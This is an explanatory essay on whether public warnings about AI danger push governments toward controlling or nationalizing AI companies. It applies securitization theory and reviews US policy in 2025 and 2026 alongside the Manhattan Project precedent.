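# Do warnings about AI danger lead governments to take control of AI?

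## What securitization means, and the ways a state can control AI

Safety warnings about AI are public statements that frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) could cause a catastrophe through misuse, accident or loss of control. Researchers, company executives and campaigners issue them, usually while asking for limits on the companies that build the models. Some people think repeated warnings backfire by convincing a government that AI is too important to leave to private firms, so that it treats AI as a national security asset and ends up running its development.

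Whether warnings about AI danger cause governments to take control of AI depends on whether they would have done so without the warnings. That is hard to judge without a theory of how a danger comes to justify emergency powers, such as securitization theory from international relations. It is also hard to judge without defining "control", since a government can control a technology in many ways without owning it.

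### How an issue becomes a security issue

In *Securitization and Desecuritization* (1995), a founding text of the theory, Ole Wæver argued that saying "security" is what philosophers of language call a "speech act", an utterance that does something in the world, as when a person makes a bet or names a ship. In his account, an official who uses the word is claiming "a special right to use whatever means are necessary" to block some development. This differs from the ordinary view of a security threat as a fact that exists before anyone mentions it.

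In 1998 Wæver, Barry Buzan and Jaap de Wilde developed the idea into a five-part framework in their book *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*. A securitizing actor makes a securitizing move, which is a statement that something threatens the survival of a referent object. The referent object is whatever the speaker wants to protect, often the nation. It needs "a legitimate claim to survival", a phrase from the book that Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) quotes. The speaker addresses an audience, meaning the people whose acceptance the move needs, who may be voters, legislators or a handful of officials. Securitization happens only if they accept the move. The state can then take extraordinary measures, which are steps outside the normal rules of politics.

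*Securitization Theory*, a textbook chapter by Baele and Thomson, applies these terms to the Covid-19 pandemic. In March 2020 President Emmanuel Macron (the securitizing actor) told the French public (the audience) that France was "at war" with the virus (the move), and that he had to protect citizens and the cohesion of the nation (the referent objects). The extraordinary measures in France and elsewhere included lockdowns and curfews. In the United States they extended to manufacturing when, on April 2, 2020, President Trump put two cabinet secretaries in charge of coordinating the production of certain medical supplies.

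The size of a danger doesn't determine whether governments treat it as a security threat. Critical Legal Thinking gives the example of road accidents, which kill many more people each year than terrorists do. Governments handle road safety through ordinary law, but have responded to terrorism with mass surveillance and war.

A securitizing move does not lead to securitization if the audience rejects the speaker's claim (Eroukhmanoff, 2018, *Securitisation Theory*). Wæver gives the example of Eastern Europe, where for decades communist governments could shut down a challenge by calling it a threat to order. Wæver argues that this stopped working in 1989 because people inside the ruling elite no longer believed such claims themselves, and nobody would step forward to issue the call to order. Public opinion had not suddenly changed, since the regimes had long lacked legitimacy. The audience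 that decides the matter may therefore be very small. A warning about AI could succeed with a dozen officials without persuading voters, or the reverse.

Who gives the warning also matters. Wæver wrote in 1995 that security is articulated "only from a specific place, in an institutional voice, by elites". By that standard, a researcher who signs an open letter about AI cannot securitize anything. The 1998 book also counts lobbyists and pressure groups as possible securitizing actors. Eroukhmanoff describes an intermediate role, the "functional actor", filled by journalists, academics and think tanks who help shape the story about a threat but lack the power to move it out of normal politics. Most people who issue safety warnings seem to fit this role, though the head of a large AI company is harder to classify. If so, someone in office has to repeat their warning for AI to be securitized,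 and that person can change the referent object from humanity to the nation.

Wæver already had a similar worry about warnings backfiring. By the late 1980s environmentalists had begun to call environmental damage a security threat, because the label signals urgency. Wæver thought this unwise, and argued in 1995 that securitizing a problem tends to bring on "threat, defense, and often state-centered solutions", which suit an invasion better than a polluted river. Baele and Thomson report that Stefan Elbe later made a similar point about HIV/AIDS, arguing that the security label brought attention and resources but also pushed the response away from civil society and toward military and intelligence organizations. These scholars describe a tendency they mostly disliked, but their arguments don't measure how often it prevails.

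### Whether the words do the work

Securitization theory's founders never quite resolved where an utterance gets its force, which is a problem for anyone using the theory to explain what a government did. Stritzel (2007), in *Towards a Theory of Securitization*, distinguishes two versions of the theory. On the "internalist" reading, an utterance has force of its own and can even create the speaker's authority. On the "externalist" reading, its force comes from its context, such as the speaker's position and what the audience already believes. Stritzel finds the two readings together on a single page of the 1998 book, which describes securitization as both an utterance and a social process.

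The founders did make some room for context. They listed three conditions that help a move succeed:

- the speaker follows the usual grammar of security talk, with its stress on survival and urgency;
- the speaker has authority in the eyes of the audience;
- the alleged threat has features that make it easier to accept.

*High vs. Low AGI* (2025) applies the last of these to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across the full range of mental work. The paper predicts little resistance to an abstract account of the danger because few people have direct experience that would contradict it. That may be right, but people can also ignore a danger they have never experienced.

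Stritzel sides with the externalists and complains that the founders leave the audience vague. When there are several audiences, the framework doesn't specify which one counts or when it has been persuaded. Thierry Balzacq had raised a related objection in 2005. According to Baele and Thomson, he wanted a more active audience and more attention to power relations and setting. McDonald (2008), in *Securitization and the Construction of Security*, goes further and doubts that speech is always what matters. Images and bureaucratic routine can also lead people to see a threat, and can do so gradually, with no decisive moment. Research on migration describes how border fences and shared police databases can make migrants look like a security problem even if no minister calls them one.

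These positions lead to different expectations about AI. If words alone are enough, state control should follow loud warnings almost wherever they occur. If a warning's effect depends mostly on context, the same warning should have a large effect when a government already fears a rival and a small one when it doesn't, and fear of the rival might have been enough by itself. If McDonald is right, AI could become a security asset through defense contracts, clearances and export lists. In that case, the state would have become involved even if the people who worry about catastrophe had said nothing.

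Speeches and events also tend to come together, which makes their effects hard to separate. Eroukhmanoff treats France after the Paris attacks of November 13, 2015 as a successful securitization. President François Hollande said that France was at war, imposed border controls and declared a state of emergency. But the case alone doesn't show how much the speech added to the effect of the attacks. Eroukhmanoff says that the theory focuses less on why an issue became a security matter than on how. Yet Eroukhmanoff also argues that Guantanamo Bay and secret drone strikes would probably not have existed without the language of the War on Terror, which is a claim about why, and offers no comparison to support it.

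Baele and Thomson note that studies of securitization rarely make their methods clear, and they quote an earlier article that Baele co-wrote, which called methods "the Achilles' heel of securitisation studies". For the question of whether warnings lead to state control, the remedy is to compare cases where people warned and the state did little with cases where the state took control and nobody had warned.

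### Threat language and risk language

Many safety warnings don't sound like Macron or Hollande. They give a probability and ask for tests. Corry, in *Securitisation and 'riskification'* (2012), argues that this is a separate kind of politics with its own consequences. Someone who speaks of a threat wants to defend a valued object against it, and that calls for emergency powers. Someone who speaks of a risk wants to govern the conditions that make harm possible, and that calls for precaution. (Compare an approaching army with a river that may flood. The army brings mobilization, and the river brings building codes and insurance.)

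Warnings about AI can describe threats, risks, or both in one document. Wæver held that security has traditionally concerned a clash of wills, in which one side tries to override another, and noted that environmental damage is generally unintentional. By that test, a hostile state's use of AI for cyberattacks is a classic threat, and a laboratory accident looks more like a risk. Loss of control is harder to classify, because nobody intends it but people often describe the AI system as though it were an adversary.

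Climate change is the best evidence that frightening language need not lead to emergency powers. Methmann and Rothe observe in *Politics for the day after tomorrow* (2012) that climate politics is full of talk of crisis and apocalypse but has rarely led to extraordinary measures. It has instead led to piecemeal, technical policies typical of risk management. They attribute this to the way the politics of apocalypse mixes the logic of security with the logic of risk. The comparison with AI is imperfect because AI, unlike carbon dioxide, has obvious military uses.

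### When the thing to protect is humanity

The referent object of the gravest safety warnings is all of humanity. In *Macrosecuritisation and security constellations* (2009), Buzan and Wæver call securitization on a scale above the nation "macrosecuritization". Their school had earlier expected most securitization to happen at the level of states and similar groups, because such groups easily cast one another as threats and because speakers have trouble finding an audience for anything larger. Humanity has no parliament or army, so a person who warns on its behalf must in practice warn particular governments, each of which answers for a particular nation.

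The Canadian scholar Nathan Sears wrote his dissertation on why states keep failing to take extraordinary action against dangers to the whole species. He argues, in the abstract reproduced in the memorial post *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, that the outcome depends on which of two competing narratives the great powers adopt. In "humanity securitization", the danger itself is the enemy and everyone must be protected from it. In "national securitization", the nation must be protected, usually from a rival state that might get the dangerous thing first. The great powers can agree on joint measures if they adopt the humanity narrative, but if they adopt the national one, they put their own power first and macrosecuritization fails.

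Three variables decide between the narratives:

- how stable the distribution of power among states is;
- how much power domestic securitizing actors have over the state's decision makers, and what those actors want;
- what political leaders themselves believe about the threats they face.

Sears studied atomic energy, biological weapons and AI, and writes in the abstract that failure comes when "fear of 'the Other' outweighs fear of an existential threat".

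Safety warnings are not one of the theory's variables, but they could affect the second, since the people who warn may count as domestic securitizing actors, or the third, if they change a leader's mind. The theory gives most weight to great-power rivalry, which has its own causes. On this account, an abstract warning about AI would be more likely to get the intended response if the US and China were not competing.

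Sears still thought that security for humanity was worth pursuing, and proposed "existential security" as a framework for it. *Existential security* (Hobson and Corry, 2023) notes that Sears presents such security positively, as both attainable and desirable. Wæver, by contrast, preferred to move problems out of the language of security and back into ordinary politics. But even Sears cautioned that treating dangers to humanity as national security problems could make them worse.

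The theory explains why states fail to cooperate, but it does not imply that a state where the national narrative dominates will take over its own companies. It might well leave them alone. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) finds that race framing, which describes AI as a contest that a country must win against a rival, supplies "a nearly irresistible argument against meaningful regulation". Google and OpenAI both used the language of competition and national security when the US government asked for comments on its AI Action Plan. National securitization can therefore lead to less control as well as more, and a case where officials talk about China but do nothing to the laboratories is not evidence for a takeover.

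### A scale of state control

Governments that regard AI as a security matter can still respond in different ways. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026), which compares the United States, the European Union and China, treats talk of existential risk as a securitizing move. It finds that securitization theory explains well how AI reached the security agenda but explains little about how officials then put the concern into practice, which depends on institutions. In China, for example, officials see threats as challenges to social stability and national development, and respond with comprehensive, state-centered regulation.

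It helps, then, to record the measures separately from the rhetoric. The steps below run from the lightest to the heaviest.

| Step | What the government does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary testing | Examines models before release, with the company's consent | The US AI Safety Institute's 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Mandatory testing or licensing | Forbids a product or activity until it has passed a test or received a license | US approval of new medicines |
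| Limits on access and export | Decides who may buy or use the technology | The 2022 US controls on sales of advanced chips to China |
| Compelled supply | Orders companies to produce or deliver what it needs | The US order on medical supplies in April 2020 |
| Equity stakes | Becomes a part-owner | The US government's stake of about 10% in Intel, from 2025 |
| A single state-run project | Brings the work together under its own direction | The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs |

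The order is rough, because ownership and control are different things. A strict license can bind a company more tightly than a small shareholding. When the US government took its stake in Intel, it accepted no board seat and agreed to vote with the board on most questions, so its large stake gave it little say in running the company. In 2008 the government took charge of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac and installed new leadership, while private investors continued to hold shares. The government can also exercise control without owning any shares, as it does when US regulators license privately owned nuclear plants and station resident inspectors inside them.

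Applied to AI companies, this last pattern is called soft nationalization. A government gains control through contracts, orders and oversight without taking ownership. The argument for expecting it is that a full takeover would be difficult and governments have many other ways to gain control. Companies such as Google and Meta have tied their frontier laboratories closely to the rest of their business, so a seizure would meet enormous legal and political resistance. American officials also tend to believe that private competition gives the country its lead, and would hesitate to end it. They could instead require approval for large training runs, vet a laboratory's customers, place permanent liaisons on its premises, or set up a joint management committee like the War Industries Board of the First World War. A government can add these measures one at a time as its worries grow, until it becomes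 hard to distinguish regulating a company from nationalizing it.

A researcher who looks only for a new Manhattan Project could miss most state control of AI. It is more useful to ask, in each case, who decides what a company trains, whom it may serve and when it may release a model.

The forecast of soft nationalization rests on AI's usefulness to armies and intelligence services, and on the US government's long-standing determination to stay ahead of its rivals. Loss of control over AI is one of several official concerns in the forecast, alongside cyberattacks, autonomous weapons and economic disruption. If the forecast is right, much of the government control it predicts would have happened even if nobody had published a safety warning.

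## The argument that warnings lead to state takeover, step by step

Some people give safety warnings more weight than the forecast of soft nationalization does. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* is the fullest statement of this view from 2026. It accepts that military usefulness and competition with China already pull AI companies toward the state, but argues that the companies' own leaders add to the pressure. The more they describe advanced AI as close to a weapon or decisive for civilization, it argues, the more they "make the case for exceptional state authority" over who may use a model and when a company may release it.

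To conclude that warnings cause state control, one needs six premises:

1. A safety warning is a securitizing move.
2. Officials accept it.
3. Where the speaker meant a threat to humanity, officials hear a threat to the nation, or a weapon the nation ought to have.
4. They therefore take control of AI companies.
5. Limits on the companies speed this up, because they remove private developers and leave security agencies exempt.
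6. Without the warnings, the state would not have taken control, or would have done so later.

The first five steps describe a route from a warning to state control. They could all be true even if the warning made no difference, because a government can hear a warning, believe it, and still do what it would have done without it.

### Whether warnings securitize AI

A statement that AI could kill everyone looks like a textbook securitizing move. But many people who warn about AI ask for tests and treaties, which is closer to the language of risk that Corry distinguished from the language of threat. In *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) tried to measure the mix of these two languages in the United States. They collected 25 texts from government bodies, technical and scientific organizations, and the press, tagged passages with 30 codes, such as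 "adversary" and "regulation", and counted how often each code appeared and which codes appeared together.

"Security" came first with 1,367 uses and "risk" second with 1,135, compared with 575 for "militarization", 383 for "threat" and 255 for "adversary". American texts that discuss rules for AI mostly discuss risks and seldom enemies. "Regulation" appeared with "risk" 66 times, with "threat" 7 times and with "adversary" once.

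Safety warnings have used both threat language and risk language. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells class it as threat language on behalf of humanity. They class the statements of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings among scientists, as risk language on behalf of humanity, because those statements called for research and international governance but no emergency measures. The first premise is therefore true of only some warnings.

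The government texts also differed:

| Text | Share of codings for "regulation" | Share for "militarization" |
|---|---|---|
| Interim report of the National Security Commission on AI, 2019 | 3.34% | 10.67% |
| President Biden's executive order on AI, October 2023 | 20.32% | 1.60% |

The 2019 report, from a body that advised the president and Congress, also referred to China 696 times. A 2020 report by the Congressional Research Service was even more militarized, with "militarization" at 43.7%. The timing is evidence against blaming the warnings, because the most militarized official texts came out before the extinction statement, and the executive order that followed it by five months mostly used the language of regulation. But three documents are too few to settle the question, and the study offers other explanations, namely that security bodies talk about enemies as part of their job and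 that the first Trump administration emphasized threats more than the Biden administration did.

The counts have other limits. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells picked government documents that explicitly discussed AI alongside national security, technological risks or emerging threats, which partly explains why "security" is so prominent. Long documents count for more in the totals than short ones. For the press, they relied on CNN and The New York Times. Most importantly, they coded only what people wrote, so the counts can't show whether an audience believed it or what a government did next.

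### Whether officials accept the warnings

For most of 2025, American officials did not take warnings about AI danger seriously. In February, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that the AI future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, spoke of a "doomer industrial complex".

Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* describes how the same administration changed course in the spring of 2026. Anthropic had built a model called Mythos that was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and had given about 50 companies a preview. The White House opposed Anthropic's plan to extend access to about 120, and officials began to discuss a formal government review of new models before release. On the first day of his second term, President Trump had revoked a Biden order with a similar requirement.

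A demonstrated capability persuaded these officials after years of warnings had failed to. A warning may have contributed, since Anthropic itself had called the model too dangerous for general release, so the officials received the evidence and the warning together. But the claim they accepted was narrower than those in most safety warnings. An official can believe that Mythos endangers computer networks without believing that AI might escape human control. *High vs. Low AGI* predicts this kind of unevenness, with securitization succeeding in some areas of AI and meeting friction where talk of a threat doesn't match people's working experience.

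### From a threat to humanity to a threat to the nation

In January 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that selling advanced chips to China was "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". Two months later, during Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over how the military could use its models, Ben Thompson took the comparison literally in Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment*. He argued that if a private company built nuclear weapons and tried to dictate terms to the US military, the government would have every reason to destroy the company. He therefore thought that unless Anthropic accepted a subordinate position, the government would either destroy it or remove Amodei.

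This shows how someone can get from "AI is as dangerous as a nuclear weapon" to "the state must control whoever has it". But it is a poor example of officials misinterpreting a warning about danger to humanity, because Amodei's remark was about a rival nation. The Cairo Review complains that Amodei habitually combines the case for guarding against catastrophe with the case for keeping ahead of China.

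A proper test needs speakers who named only humanity as threatened. In *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024) studied debates on international control of atomic energy in the 1940s and on climate cooperation from 1987 to 1992. They conclude that no attempt to macrosecuritize either danger has succeeded. This supports the half of the premise that says officials rarely act for humanity when asked. But instead of starting a national program, they may do very little, as with climate change.

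American policy language up to 2025 gives the premise little help. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* maps which words occur near one another in official texts from 2023 to 2025. In the American ones "risk" had the most connections, and the words most closely tied to "safety" were "robustness" and "reliability", which are an engineer's concerns. (The texts all predate Mythos.)

In *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues against comparing AI to a nuclear weapon. He says a nuclear bomb does one thing, while AI is more like industrialization. Industrialization also produced terrible weapons, and he argues that free societies dealt with them by banning or regulating particular uses without seizing every factory. He adds that the government can buy from half a dozen other AI companies. These are good reasons for officials not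 to think of AI as a bomb, but they aren't evidence of what officials actually think, and a government could still act on the analogy.

Hobson and Corry doubt that a speaker can avoid the problem by always speaking for humanity rather than for a nation. They trace the modern grammar of security to the institutions of "national security" that replaced ministries of war from around 1940, especially in the United States, and they think it still includes an "us and them", an emergency, and a sovereign who decides what survival requires. Applying it to the whole planet may only produce national security practices on a larger scale, controlled by whichever states are already strongest. Someone also has to define humanity and decide what protecting it means.

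Hobson and Corry also worry about describing dangers as risks rather than threats, even though "risk" sounds milder. Risks are everywhere, so a state that tries to protect people from all of them has no obvious place to stop. They cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis", which they think leads to surveillance of the entire planet. Their argument is conceptual, and they give no case in which an appeal on behalf of humanity led to a national takeover. But it is a reason to doubt that people who warn about AI can avoid the problem just by choosing better words.

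A more hopeful possibility is that officials shift their concern from humanity to the nation, but humanity benefits anyway. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells give the example of a government that makes AI companies guard their models against Chinese theft. The government acts out of rivalry, but the same protections also keep terrorists from stealing the models.

### From fear to control

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* found that talk of national security can also shield companies from regulation. For example, Fortune (2026) reported that an executive order Trump signed in December 2025 weakened state-level rules on the grounds that global dominance required companies "free to innovate without cumbersome regulation".

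Wiblin (2026), in *Are Anthropic and its supporters hypocritical, naive, and anti-democratic?*, asks what a government would do if it had really concluded that AI companies were building something like private nuclear weapons. He would expect it to deal with the whole industry, propose legislation, stop the designs from leaking to China, and keep AI researchers roughly on its side. In the Pentagon dispute, the administration did none of this. Instead, it punished a single company for refusing its contract terms. Wiblin infers that fear of AI wasn't the motive. That is reasonable, though frightened governments don't always act sensibly.

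The usual reply is that control comes in stages. The Cairo Review expects the US government to start with visibility, through reporting rules and evaluations. The government would then move to conditional permission, with a say over some training runs and releases, and later to operational integration, with classified development and priority access to hardware. Outright nationalization would become a serious option only if these measures fell short, or in a crisis. Even then, a seizure might gain little because, as jhallard notes in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, what a few researchers know can separate a leading laboratory from a middling one, and those researchers could leave.

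By that account, the United States had not moved far toward state control by early June 2026. On June 2 Trump signed an order under which companies may voluntarily give the government up to 30 days of early access to their most capable models. Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026) lists the National Security Agency among the bodies that must carry it out. But Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* points out that the order includes an explicit statement that it does not authorize any mandatory licensing or preclearance. A voluntary system is the lowest step on the scale of state control, although the government went further the same month when it temporarily restricted access to Anthropic's newest models.

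Low steps are also weak evidence that governments are acting out of fear. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells observe that governments already routinely require reports and test results from drug and aircraft makers. They think a regime that registered, monitored and controlled every AI system above some capability level would probably need securitization first.

### Whether limits on companies speed it up

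If a law forbade companies to train models above a certain size but exempted the security agencies, the only developers left at the frontier would work for the state. No such law exists in the US, but the White House's handling of Mythos was somewhat similar. According to Platformer, officials opposed wider access for private companies while working to expand access across the government.

Dwarkesh Patel makes a broader argument against giving the state powers designed for AI. He writes that terms such as "catastrophic risk" and "autonomy risk" are so vague that putting them in law would give a would-be despot "a fully loaded bazooka". If a model refused to help with mass surveillance, a government could call it a threat to national security. It could also call any model with its own sense of right and wrong an autonomy risk and ban it.

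His own evidence supports both sides. The Pentagon threatened Anthropic with a 2018 supply-chain law aimed at foreign equipment and a 1950 law for wartime production, neither of which was about AI safety. A government apparently doesn't need an AI law to coerce an AI company. Declining to regulate is also dangerous. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that the administration's refusal to regulate the most powerful laboratories left it dependent on a company it was openly fighting. The Cairo Review adds that when nobody has settled who may delay a release, officials improvise during a crisis and then ask for more authority.

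Wiblin thinks people confuse the issue by judging every government action only by whether it means more or less control. Someone can want a fire chief to have the power to close streets and still object when the chief closes them to collect bribes. That is true, and it rebuts a charge of hypocrisy, but it doesn't address Patel's prediction about what officials will do with the power once they have it. Whether a limit speeds up a takeover seems to depend on how it is written, especially whether it binds the agencies as well as the companies and whether a court can review it.

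### Whether the state would have acted anyway

The Cairo Review names four developments that could push Washington toward heavy control:

- a model crosses a recognized threshold of danger;
- the government learns of a major advance too late;
- the military comes to depend on frontier models;
- a rival state achieves a breakthrough.

Warnings have an obvious role only in the first of the four, where a company's admission that a model is unsafe to release adds to the pressure. The other three could happen even if nobody had ever mentioned extinction.

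In Noahpinion's *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?*, the economics writer Noah Smith similarly sees the Pentagon dispute as a power struggle between a corporation and a nation-state, with messaging secondary. If he is right, the government would have treated a company with a quieter chief executive the same way once its models were useful enough.

Defenders of the argument can still say that the warnings made control come sooner or determined which agency took charge. AI moves so fast that even a few months could matter. But the claim that control came sooner fits almost any sequence of events, since some warning will always have come before some measure. To make the claim testable, its defenders have to say when the state would have acted without the warnings, and why at that point.

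### Three versions of the argument

People who say that "AI hype" or "doomerism" leads to nationalization can mean three quite different things.

The argument's first claim is that warnings of catastrophe invite a takeover. David Sacks is its best-known recent proponent, although the warnings he blamed were not mainly about catastrophe. On June 5, 2026, after leaving his post as AI czar, he responded on X to a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders that would give the government half of the leading AI companies. Sacks blamed the bill's appeal, even among conservatives, on AI executives who had played up the technology's enormous risks without explaining its benefits, as Ma (2026) reported in *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*. He wrote that Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman had begun to retract their claims of massive job loss, but that "the damage to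 public trust is done".

Sacks wrote that he could "almost support the Sanders proposal as a stupidity tax", but he opposed it. He thought nationalization would speed up a "corporate-government fusion" that was already under way, and that a central government AI could bring a Chinese-style social credit system to America. His causal story differs from the six premises because the claims he singled out were about jobs, and their audience was a public that wanted a share of the companies rather than officials who wanted a weapon. Even if Sacks was right about the Sanders bill, it wouldn't follow that warnings about loss of control lead security agencies to take over laboratories.

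In a second version of the argument, the cause of state takeover is the framing of AI as a race. If America must beat China, the government has a reason to direct the companies developing AI. This version doesn't depend on safety warnings, and many people who describe AI as a race dislike safety rules. The evidence for it is mixed, because people have also used the same framing to keep government out.

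According to the third version, predictions of a takeover help to bring it about. Fortune (2026) quoted Alex Karp, the head of the defense software company Palantir, as saying that he had been telling other technology leaders for six months that "we're going to be nationalized". Karp meant this as advice to behave better, and complained about companies that blame layoffs on AI. But an official who keeps hearing that nationalization is coming may start to prepare for it.

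One person can do all three, as Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, did in a 2024 essay that warned of danger, described a race with China and predicted a government project. But the versions of the argument call for different remedies. Someone who accepts the first would tell researchers to say less about catastrophe, which wouldn't help if talk about China or confident forecasts led governments to take control.

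### Leicht's self-fulfilling prophecy

The policy analyst Anton Leicht makes the fullest case for the third version in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation*. He wrote it in March 2025, a week after the release of *Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper proposing that great powers deter one another from building destabilizing AI by threatening sabotage. Leicht objected to the paper's underlying assumption that national security agencies would soon play a leading part in AI whatever anyone did.

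Leicht uses "securitisation" more loosely than Wæver did, to mean that AI capabilities, or decisions about them, move from civilian and commercial circles to the national security world. This shift is a matter of degree, with the Manhattan Project at one end, energy production in the middle, and computers and the internet near the other end. He is therefore tracking something closer to state control than to the acceptance of a threat.

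Leicht argued that in early 2025 this was mostly not happening. The Pentagon's AI contracts were a tiny part of its budget. He also saw no sign of a secret program, since no major researchers had joined one and the military had neither bought AI chips on a massive scale nor pushed hard to adapt its command structures. When Trump presented Stargate, a $500 billion private investment in computing for OpenAI, he talked almost entirely about civilian risks and benefits, although he could easily have boasted about its military value. The Chinese Communist Party seemed about as involved in AI as in infrastructure or car manufacturing, and much less involved than in its military contractors.

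He also listed reasons to expect this to last. Chatbots and similar products earn money, so companies develop AI without orders from the state, and venture capital pays for it. Competition among American laboratories keeps them from growing complacent. Nuclear weapons might never have existed without government money and direction, but AI needs neither. Leicht also thought general-purpose models had much less military value in the near term than economic value. Taking control would cost a great deal and offend the "tech right", the part of Trump's coalition that cared most about AI. Even a China hawk could see that America was winning and would have little reason to disrupt that. Leicht allowed that an external shock could overcome these barriers.

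If securitization was so uncertain, why did so many people predict it? Leicht suspected that some of them stood to gain:

- Leading AI developers could use close ties with the government to shut out newer competitors.
- Companies that sell AI to the military would find contracts and investors more easily.
- Safety advocates might get a hearing from Republicans, who would not regulate a commercial product but might want a strategic asset to be reliable.
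- Some people simply used "the government will step in" as a way of saying that AI was going to be a very big deal.

Others then adjusted to what they believed was a trend. They presented their own causes as security issues and spent money and drafted policies to match, which made the trend real. In the process, people stopped asking whether securitization was a good idea.

Leicht thought a state takeover would be bad for five reasons. It would weaken outside scrutiny, because officials could tell experts that those outside government lacked the secret facts, and could withhold decisions from the public. It would be irreversible once companies had their contracts and the Pentagon had its budget line. It would restrict the world's access to AI, and the resulting inequality could lead to armed conflict. It would damage the competition and investment behind America's lead. And it could make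 AI less safe by turning a commercial race into a military one.

The essay's argument is weakest on causation. Leicht shows that people had motives to predict securitization and describes how a prediction might spread, but he doesn't identify any decision an official made because of one. He also concedes that the forecasters might simply be right about AI's importance to national security.

### What 2026 has overtaken

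Several of Leicht's observations no longer hold. In July 2025 Anthropic signed a Pentagon deal worth up to $200 million, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic and the Pentagon Need Real Alignment on AI* (2026). That is still a tiny share of the defense budget, but Anthropic's models later ran in classified systems. The military value of general-purpose AI also no longer looks marginal. The Cairo Review cites reports that the National Security Agency was using Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks.

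Leicht also expected an administration friendly to the technology industry to avoid heavy-handed intervention. But in March 2026 the administration made Anthropic the first American company to be labeled a "supply chain risk" (Quartz, 2026), under laws that Congress had written for use against foreign adversaries.

Other parts of the essay have held up better. Private money still funds frontier AI, several companies still compete, and the government has not merged them into one project. The Cairo Review finds no evidence that China's leading AI laboratories are deeply involved in the military industry, and expects Beijing to keep steering them rather than seize them. Leicht has kept to his position, telling ChinaTalk in 2026 that offering the government equity or "golden shares" (shares with special veto rights) in AI companies would backfire.

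None of this proves that the warnings caused the changes of 2026, which followed a contract dispute and a model with alarming skills. Mythos may be the external shock that Leicht said could overcome the barriers he described.

### Questions to ask of each case

The argument has to be tested on particular episodes, from the atomic bomb to the events of 2026. Six questions apply to all of them:

1. **Who warned, and on whose behalf?** A physicist who fears an enemy's bomb and a physicist who fears for humanity are making different moves, and only the second tests whether officials change what they hear.
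2. **Who acted?** If the officials who took control had never heard the warning, or had dismissed it, it probably wasn't the cause.
3. **What reasons did they state?** Stated reasons can be pretexts. But a frightening danger makes a good excuse, so it means more when officials leave the danger out than when they mention it.
4. **How far up the scale of state control did they go?** Voluntary testing and a state monopoly are both "control", and a warning might explain one and not the other.
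5. **For how long?** An order that lapses within weeks is weak evidence of a takeover, even if it was severe.
6. **What would have happened anyway?** The best evidence is a plan that predates the warning, or a comparable technology that the state took over, or left alone, without one.

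## Atomic energy, 1939 to 1946

The atomic bomb is the case that best fits the argument that warnings of danger lead governments to take control of a technology. In 1939 physicists warned President Franklin Roosevelt that an enormously powerful bomb might be possible, and three years later the US Army was running a secret project to build one. In 1946 Congress gave the government a legal monopoly on the fissionable material used in such bombs.

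Physicists gave two different warnings. In 1939 a few feared a German bomb and wanted the American government to do more. In 1945 and 1946 a much larger group, including some of the same people, feared for humanity and wanted to end national control of the bomb.

### The Einstein–Szilard letter

In December 1938 two chemists in Berlin found that uranium atoms split when neutrons hit them. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled to the United States, feared that Germany would use the discovery to build a weapon, so he and Albert Einstein drafted a letter to Roosevelt. In the letter, dated August 2, 1939, Einstein wrote that extremely powerful bombs were conceivable. He added that Germany had stopped selling uranium and that German physicists were studying it, as the Department of Energy's *August 2, 1939* records.

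Roosevelt didn't hear the message for more than two months, until Alexander Sachs, an economist and a friend of the president, presented it on October 11. Gosling (1999), in *The Manhattan Project*, writes that Roosevelt was noncommittal that day and worried about finding the money, but was persuaded over breakfast the next morning. He set up an Advisory Committee on Uranium, which first met on October 21. In early 1940 the committee recommended limited research, and it spent $6,000, according to Blank (2023), in *Before there was Oppenheimer there was Vannevar Bush*.

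By early 1941 the committee had concluded that atomic bombs were possible in theory but unlikely to be built soon, and the matter nearly ended there. The historian Alex Wellerstein thinks that if it had, the United States would probably not have had a bomb ready by the summer of 1945 (Wellerstein 2014, *A bomb without Einstein?*).

News from Britain changed the American effort. In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, calculated that a bomb would need only 1 to 10 kilograms of uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that splits most readily. A British government committee, code-named MAUD, followed up and found that a bomb would be much easier to build than the Americans believed. It sent the physicist Mark Oliphant to the United States to make sure they understood. In late 1941 Oliphant's message reached Vannevar Bush, who ran the government's wartime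 research. Bush and his allies took the work away from the Uranium Committee and sped it up. In August 1942 the Army set up its Manhattan District, which gave the project its name.

Historians disagree about how much the letter mattered. The Nuclear Museum calls it "vital", because Roosevelt responded quickly with a committee and a development program followed in 1941. Wellerstein thinks very little would have changed without it. Roosevelt had already heard about fission from others, so he might have set up a similar committee anyway. And the project may not have needed the committee, since Bush had to push it aside.

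Wellerstein's account is more convincing because it explains the two lost years, while the museum mostly shows that the letter came first. His account also gets some support from Britain, Germany, Japan and the Soviet Union, which all started bomb programs although Einstein's letter went to none of their governments. But the British program was prompted by another warning, a memorandum from Frisch and Peierls, who also feared a German bomb. Bush, however, seems to have been moved by an estimate that a bomb would work in time to matter in the war. Mythos had a similar effect on American officials in 2026.

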